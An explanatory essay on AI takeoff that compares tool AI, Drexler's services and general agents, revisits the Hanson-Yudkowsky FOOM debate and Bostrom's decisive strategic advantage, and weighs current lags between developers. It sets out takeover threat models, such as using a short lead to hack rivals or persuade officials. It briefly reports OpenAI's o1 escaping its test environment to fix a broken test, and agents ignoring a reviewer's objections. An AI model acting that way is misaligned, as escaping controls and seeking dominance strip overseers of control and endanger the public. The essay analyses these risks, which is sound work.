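A tool AI, in Karnofsky's sense, works out which action would best achieve a goal and then shows the result to a person. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. An agent also works out the best action, but then carries it out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate these two steps, and that a general AI should by default work like the software that people already had.

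A tool AI in this sense need not be specialised, since it could know about everything as long as people took all the actions. But Karnofsky also thought specialised tools might change the world beyond recognition before any AI was better than people at everything. He said computers already outdid people in a growing number of fields, and he thought a sudden jump to AI that was better at everything was unlikely.

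He had said this more directly in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. Karnofsky expected "useful, revolutionary narrow A.I.s" before a general system, even if the general system arrived within 20 years. He also expected that in any given field, a person working with a computer would surpass unaided people before a computer alone did. But he didn't rule out a sudden arrival. Computers had overtaken people at arithmetic practically overnight, and he thought the same could happen with prediction if researchers worked out how people do it.

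Tallinn objected that specialised systems, and the people relying on them, would be open to attack in whatever areas the systems handled badly. He also argued that a question-answering system would be one small step from being an agent, because someone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asked it what to do next and carried out the answers. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably possible, but doubted that sensible developers would do it before they were confident it was safe.

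### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would build agents even if they had capable tools, because agents are more useful. People use Google Maps to get somewhere, and a car that drives itself there saves them more effort than good directions. Waiting for a person's approval also takes time. By Amdahl's law, that delay matters more as the software gets faster, and in high-speed trading it would be crippling.

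People may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. By Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the programs' suggestions, and from about 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, including errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Human players now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves.

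Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the point on a line between 0 and 1 where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". With randomly chosen examples, it needs roughly 1,000 to locate the point to within a thousandth. If it can choose each example, it needs only about ten, because testing the middle of the remaining range halves that range, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

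Gwern's more general argument is that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool. This is true, but a company can't use it to work out which of the two it can build with a given budget. He accepts that agents can be harder to build and need more computing power to train.

These arguments work better against Karnofsky than against Drexler. A service can choose its own training examples and still have a narrow job, and Drexler expected many services to be agents with limited tasks. Work that belongs to no single service is a bigger problem for Drexler's model.

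### A project with ten steps

Suppose a project to improve some training code has ten steps, and each takes a person eight hours. Specialised tools can do nine of the steps in six minutes each. The tenth is to decide which results are worth building on, and no tool can do it. A general system needs half an hour for every step, five times as long as the tools, but it can do all ten.

| Who does the work | First nine steps | Tenth step | Total |
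|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 hours | 8 hours | 80 hours |
| Tools and a person | 0.9 hours | 8 hours | 8.9 hours |
| General system | 4.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 5 hours |
| General system that uses the tools | 0.9 hours | 0.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The general system finishes before the tools and the person do, even though it is slower than the tools at nine of the ten steps. It could take up to 53 minutes a step and still finish first. Making the tools faster would hardly help, because even instant tools would save only 54 minutes. More copies of the tools wouldn't help either, because one person can complete the tenth step for only one project per working day, and the other projects would have to wait.

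The result depends on the general system's judgement. If it chose badly in half of its projects and an automatic check caught every failure, each success would take ten hours on average, which is slower than the tools and the person. Better tools could also shorten the human step. If they presented the results so clearly that the person needed only half an hour to decide, the second row would fall to 1.4 hours as well.

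Human participation can delay research, so Drexler proposes that people instead set its goals and monitor its results while it continues. He applies this only to basic research, because applications affect the world directly and often need much more human involvement. But if people stop making the decision in the tenth step, some service has to make it, and good research decisions draw on a very broad understanding of the work.

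### Work that doesn't divide neatly

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued this point in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), which he wrote after several conversations with Drexler. He used the essay itself as an example. Writing it required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote. He found it hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them, because the first would have to pass on an understanding that was still changing.

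Ngo's other arguments concern efficiency. People use much the same mental abilities for most tasks, so if many services needed similar abilities, it would probably be more efficient to build those abilities into one system, especially if it could pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. He thought such a system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

He accepted AI with separate parts but objected to people having to design those parts, or even understand what each one did, since systems that learned their own internal organisation were already doing better. One of Drexler's own examples supports this objection. In a 2017 translation system, a manager network sent pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks, which came to specialise in different features of language. Drexler cited this to show that specialisation arises naturally, but the experts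 learned their roles by training together as parts of one system, without anyone assigning those roles in advance.

New problems are harder still, because even with a full set of good services, an overseer has to work out which ones a new task needs and how to combine them. Ngo thought this overseer would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, which would make it very similar to the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of smaller services too. If so, they would disagree mainly about whether such an overseer could compete with a single system.

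### General systems that use and build tools

The last row of the table describes a system with the tools' speed and the general system's judgement. Drexler expected something similar, predicting that neural networks would use ordinary software, including physics simulations and programs for symbolic mathematics, much as people do.

A general model that plays mediocre chess can run Stockfish and play its moves, so the large gap between language models and chess engines matters only when the model has to play unaided. The same is true in other fields, provided the model has access to the tool, recognises when to use it, and can prepare the input and interpret the output. These conditions are not trivial. Stockfish can show that a move is strong, but a student who wants to know why still needs an explanation in words.

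A general system can also build specialised tools, much as Karpathy's agent improved the training of a small language model. Suppose a general model costs 10 cents per answer, while a small model would cost $5,000 to develop and then a tenth of a cent per answer. The small model becomes cheaper after about 50,500 answers. A good general agent could do this calculation, train the small model and hand the work over to it.

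A general model can provide what Drexler called the service of developing new services. He wrote that a broad, well-integrated set of services that could keep extending itself would already be a general AI, even if it were not a single agent. By that definition, a general model with good tools may be nearly the same thing as a set of services with a good overseer.

### Where the tools keep their advantage

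Access to a tool doesn't always give a general system all of the tool's advantages. A model that reasons about every chess position before it calls Stockfish is slower and more expensive than Stockfish alone. The model can avoid this by writing a short program that calls Stockfish directly, but then Stockfish is doing the work by itself. Where speed or cost matters most, the general model is most useful for building such programs.

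Private data are a more lasting obstacle. If a company has years of measurements from its own factories, an outside AI can't train an equivalent tool, however good it is at AI research. The company might sell access to the tool's answers, but it could also raise the price or cut off a competitor. The obstacle only lasts if the data contain something that isn't available elsewhere. Measurements of a physical process are harder to replace than Bloomberg's private archive, which didn't keep BloombergGPT ahead of GPT-4 for long.

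The owner of a specialised tool can also rent a general model. A weather service, for example, could keep its own forecasting system and have a language model write the warnings. In fields like this, the general model's developer may supply a useful part of the product while the tool's owner keeps the part that is hard to copy.

### How the predictions look in 2026

Drexler was largely right about how AI would improve AI. Companies use many models, experiments and ordinary programs in their research, and people choose the goals. Progress has sped up without any single system repeatedly rewriting itself to become more powerful. A released model's weights also usually stay fixed while people use it, which fits his distinction between developing a system and using it.

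Drexler was much less right about specialisation. He underestimated how useful a single model could be without being the best at everything. He wrote that it would be surprising if one network design were best at choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating into French, which may still be true. But he also doubted that one system could generalise across the full range of human knowledge, and found it "difficult to imagine" what that would mean. Today, the same general model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers often specialise it just by changing its instructions.

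Ngo made a similar mistake in 2019. He found it plausible that separate services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before a single superhuman system existed. For example, one service might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers. But his argument that similar tasks would favour a shared system has held up well. He also thought the first such system would probably learn by acting, perhaps in simulated worlds, whereas today's models first learn from text and only later practise tasks.

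Teams of agents superficially resemble Drexler's model: one agent plans, others run experiments or check results, and each has a limited job and budget. But the members are often copies of the same general model. The nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on weak-to-strong training had no separate specialist training and would presumably share many blind spots. Drexler's hope that services would check one another depends on their being different and on how they respond to criticism. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents kept their flawed approaches despite an AI reviewer's objections.

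Drexler also expected AI research to produce agents but not to need them. Companies now use agents for much of that research. He could fairly reply that these agents have bounded tasks and that he was arguing against self-transforming agents with open-ended goals. Still, today's agents are useful as researchers in large part because of their broad abilities.

Karnofsky's prediction about specialised tools has come true in several fields. Chess engines, AlphaFold and AlphaProof were superhuman or close to the best people before general models were much use at the same tasks. He was also right that people working with AI would come before AI working alone, at least in AI research, where people still make many of the most important decisions. But specialised tools did not transform the world before general models became widely useful. Karnofsky imagined a specialised "philosopher AI" that would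 quickly make earlier work on AI safety obsolete, and nothing like it has appeared. Most AI systems that now help with safety research are general models.

His expectation that AI would stay in tool mode held for the early chatbots, which answered questions and left the actions to people, but it no longer describes the leading products. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that companies build agents because customers want them, and that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it behave more like an agent. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

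Tallinn's "master" program was a good forecast of the scaffolds that turn today's models into agents. But a simple loop around an early language model made a poor agent, so developers also had to train models to use tools and keep going through long tasks. The best agents still fall short on the tenth step, where someone has to decide what is worth doing next.

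## Would a fast-improving system come to dominate?

A fast-improving system would probably come to dominate only if it, or the people who control it, could use a lead of a few months to do something that rivals couldn't copy or undo. Better AI brings power only once its owner turns it into money, weapons, access to other people's computers or influence over the people in charge. That takes time, during which rivals may catch up and governments may step in.

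### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether self-improvement would stay inside one project or spread across the world economy. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they debated the same themes in person in 2011, and Hanson returned to them in 2014.

Yudkowsky expected "FOOM", a fast, local jump that leaves one AI far more intelligent than anything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition of "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He expected the jump to be local because AI projects had almost nothing to sell one another. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, he pointed out that programmers could get raw data from others, such as databases of chess games, but not knowledge they could plug into their own systems. An AI could also change its own code far more easily than it could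 sell the same change to an AI with different code. Each project would therefore keep its own improvements and the further improvements they made possible.

Hanson expected improvements to spread. As Yudkowsky understood him, many AIs would each be good in their own field, much like Drexler's services, and would trade knowledge and skills. They would improve together, and the gains would go to partners and suppliers worldwide.

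Hanson based this on the three great jumps in growth he saw in the past: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely because the two could share very little. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and half from their neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. The places where industry began gained an advantage, but they still needed a large economy around them. He therefore expected the next jump to be worldwide, unless sharing information became almost as hard as it had been between humans and chimpanzees.

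They also disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky emphasised architecture, the mind's basic design. Because human brains differ so little from chimpanzee brains, he thought one or two new design insights might give a huge advantage. Hanson emphasised content, the knowledge and skills a mind has accumulated. He compared a mind to New York, whose value lies mostly in what is already there. A better-planned city in the desert would attract few people.

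Hanson was right that AI would need an enormous amount of human knowledge, which it got from human writing. But a single general model now holds much of that knowledge, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. He had doubted that anyone could automate a job like biology research without building a system that could learn many other jobs too. Yudkowsky was less right about how much developers would share. Leading developers build on the transformer, which its inventors published in 2017, and anyone can download a strong model and adapt it.

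Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky imagined how large the leading project would be. Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as a box in a basement that grows by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, before it can take over the world. But Chan and colleagues think one company could run 20 million AI researchers, which would be one for every 400 people alive. About nine more doublings would match the world's population. In the earlier worked example with an r of 1.5, nine doublings take 22 months. People would still own the land, factories and weapons, so the AI researchers would not rule the world, but they would need far less growth to do so than Hanson assumed.

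Yudkowsky also argued that trade among AIs would not protect people. Even if every AI shared its improvements with every other, nobody could install them in a human brain. He compared humanity to a country that can't adopt any new technology and that nobody can invest in. The AIs as a group could therefore leave people behind, even if no single project came to dominate.

### Bostrom's conditions for a decisive strategic advantage

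In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether a project gets one depends largely on how long takeoff lasts compared with the time gap between projects. In past technology races, he found that the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If takeoff lasts days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or years, either could happen.

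The leader also has to stop others from copying or stealing its ideas, and its AI has to have the skills that bring power. Bostrom listed strategy, persuasion, hacking, inventing technology and making money. He added a sixth skill, improving its own intelligence, and argued that an AI with that skill could acquire the other five. Like most takeoff forecasts, his argument depends on the assumption that gains in one field carry over to others.

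A project could also have a decisive advantage and not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to take control of the world. Bostrom thought an AI might be less likely to hold back, because it might lack the internal disagreements and aversion to risk that restrain governments.

The leading project may not need a sudden jump to dominate. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* includes Kokotajlo's scenario, in which one project gets massively ahead without such a jump. It also includes Yudkowsky's, which has both a sudden jump and a single winner, and Christiano's, which has neither.

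### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose a rival is three months behind the leader, and the leader's progress suddenly becomes ten times faster. The size of the gap then depends on when the rival speeds up too. The table gives the gap in months of progress at today's pace. The last column shows how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level.

| What the rival does | Gap after 3 months | Gap after a year | Time behind after a year |
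|---|---|---|---|
| Never speeds up | 30 months | 111 months | 11 months |
| Becomes 5 times faster after 3 months | 30 months | 75 months | 7.5 months |
| Becomes 10 times faster after 3 months | 30 months | 30 months | 3 months |
| Becomes 10 times faster after 1 month | 12 months | 12 months | 5 weeks |
| Becomes 10 times faster at once | 3 months | 3 months | 9 days |

The middle row shows what happens if the rival speeds up as soon as it reaches the level at which the leader did. It then goes through the same explosion three months later. The gap between their AIs is equal to two and a half years of progress at today's pace, but the leader still has only three months to use each new ability before the rival gets it.

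If progress keeps accelerating, the gap in capability keeps growing even when the rival stays exactly three months behind. In the worked example with an r of 1.5, the leader's algorithms are 1.6 times as efficient as the rival's at the start, about 3 times after 19 months, 8 times after 25 and 35 times after 28. But if the leader then reached a ceiling, the rival would reach it three months later and the gap would disappear. So the leader's advantage might be overwhelming for only a short period.

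### How far apart developers are now

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these models trail by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

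Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. By this measure, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so a single figure can be misleading. Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a version of the ECI for that field. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks the gap has broadly held since July, when it estimated 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In its latest tests on simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as a model Anthropic released in June.

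Public benchmarks may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can train for the tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the public ones but by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions.

The leader's nearest rivals are other companies with closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the ECI, and Google was closer to the top than at any time since February. No company had a measurable lead over all the others. These comparisons cover released models, though, and the largest differences may be between models that outsiders can't test.

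### What narrows a lead

One way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. The commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes how US security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI stepped up their campaign against distillation in the autumn of 2026. For about three months from late July, Chinese companies released only faster, cheaper models and no flagships, and critics took this as a sign that they had depended on distillation. 佘 considers Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out afterwards, the most direct counterexample to that claim.

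This is weak evidence, since Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved or found a way round them. But the company also says that its previous model, Kimi K3, improved mainly because of new design ideas, which can't come from copying answers. Distillation is also limited because it can help a company follow the leader but not overtake it. Following might still be enough to stop the leader from dominating, if a rival slightly behind can defend itself.

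Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. This effect could weaken if AI systems do most of the research, because fewer people would understand the latest methods and their knowledge would go out of date faster. If research moved ten times faster than it does today, a researcher who waited three months between jobs would fall as far behind as one who waits two and a half years now.

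Published research helps everyone, but companies now keep many of their training methods secret. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report to keep such information secret.

### What widens it

A follower that copies all of the leader's ideas still needs chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. With equally good models, American companies could together run about seven times as many AI researchers as Chinese companies could.

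Chips may matter even more once AI does the research. In Greenblatt's model, a company with twice as much compute for experiments as its rival makes software progress about 1.4 times as fast (2^0.45). If AI does all the research, twice as many chips also means twice as many AI researchers, so software progress is twice as fast (2^0.55 × 2^0.45).

This advantage shrinks quickly without new chips. The computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the total grows at a similar rate. A country that held 10% of the world's AI computing power and got no new chips for a year would end up with about 4%. A country that began buying or making far more chips could greatly increase its share within a year or two.

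The leader can also keep its best models to itself. If it uses each new model internally for two months before release, a rival that seems 93 days behind is really about five months behind, unless it is holding models back too. Keeping a model private stops rivals from distilling it or using it in their own research, but the company gives up the revenue from selling access.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how long such secrecy could last. Hanson pointed out that if a FOOM took two years and others noticed the AI after one, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping security for two years might be difficult but was not unheard of. A modern project would have thousands of staff and enormous data centres, so its existence would be impossible to hide, but outsiders might still not know how capable its latest model was.

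### Could specialised tools hold off a general system?

Stockfish beats every general model at chess, but the rules only let its opponent move pieces. Outside a game, a general system can look for something the specialised tool doesn't cover. For example, a perfect filter for malicious emails won't stop an attacker who phones an employee and asks for a password. Specialised tools therefore defend best when they block an entire type of attack.

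Programmers can use a proof checker to establish that a program never writes outside its own memory. If the proof describes the real program and computer correctly, even a far more intelligent attacker can't exploit that type of error and has to find another way in. Most software, however, has no such proof.

Digital defence can also be fast. Chan and colleagues think that AI could speed up attacks and defences equally, although slow decisions inside organisations may slow defenders down. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) shows how delays can help attackers. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive them. In a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used these fixes to produce working attacks on six versions of Firefox that didn't have them yet, for about $1,000 each.

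GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier, and the defenders had already solved the technical problem. Faster updates would have helped them, but a better tool for finding flaws would not. So defenders can lose to a weaker system if people and procedures slow them down.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a similar problem on a larger scale. In October 2026, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that the month became known as "Black October". The specialists who respond to attacks were under strain, but Lambert took the extra effort as a sign that the system was working. He expects the number of known flaws to rise for a long time before levelling off. Defenders may be safer once they have repaired most of the old software, but a general system with a three-month lead might attack before they finish.

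The leader has less of an advantage in fields that depend on factories. Suppose a new weapon takes two years to build, and a rival gets an equally good design three months after the leader. The leader's first weapons arrive after 24 months and the rival's after 27. While its new weapons are being built, the rival still has its existing ones, and a nuclear missile deters an attack even if the attacker has much better AI. The leader could gain more by hacking into the rival's factories and data centres to delay them, which would extend its short digital lead into a longer lead in physical production.

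In biology, specialised tools like AlphaFold can help scientists design a vaccine, but they can't remove the delays in testing and making it. Chan and colleagues add that the order of advances matters, since AI that can design a dangerous virus may arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. Defences that work against many viruses, such as better ventilation and stocks of masks, avoid some of these delays because people can prepare them in advance.

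Other contests depend on consent. A company or government may need a parliament to pass a law, a court to accept it or soldiers to obey an order. No specialised tool obviously protects a minister from a very persuasive AI. Ordinary procedures, such as requiring several people to approve a decision and giving them time to consult others, may do better. But they work only if the AI can't persuade everyone involved and nobody suspends them in an emergency.

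### Would checks on power survive?

Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks "work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". This applies within companies and governments as well as between countries. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that the paper's signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so some of the warning comes from people at the companies most likely to gain such an advantage.

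A country may be most likely to gain a decisive lead over others through computer networks, where it doesn't have to wait for factories. The danger could begin before any country has such a lead, because a government that expects its rival to become unbeatable within months has a reason to threaten or attack it first.

Within a country, a small group with secret or privileged access to the best AI could use it to persuade or threaten officials. In the longer run, AI could also do the officials' work. A leader who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI did their jobs, the leader would need far fewer. This kind of takeover requires an advantage over the country's own institutions, but not over foreign rivals.

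Others expect the spread of AI to keep power divided, which follows from Hanson's view that people copy and trade useful innovations. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano later replaced Hanson as the main defender of gradual change. In Christiano's 2018 scenario, the leader's rivals have systems nearly as good as its own. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of AI could preserve checks on power, and that progress in fields where defence is easier than attack could make the world more stable.

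The current lag of about four months supports this view only while progress stays near its present speed. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's speed. To keep power as evenly divided as it is now, followers would have to catch up in about 12 days. Training runs alone take longer than that, so followers would probably need access to the leader's weights or to models that improve without full retraining.

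Spreading the weights more widely might make a country safer from a dominant rival but more exposed to criminals and terrorists. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and that its developer can't recall it. Even with the weights, the country would need enough chips to run the model on a large scale.

Chan and colleagues suggest giving citizens and independent organisations early access to AI that can help them detect and challenge abuses of power. They also want governments to use AI to strengthen the checks between their branches, and to accept legal limits on their own use of it. Such safeguards can take years to establish, much longer than any current lag between developers.
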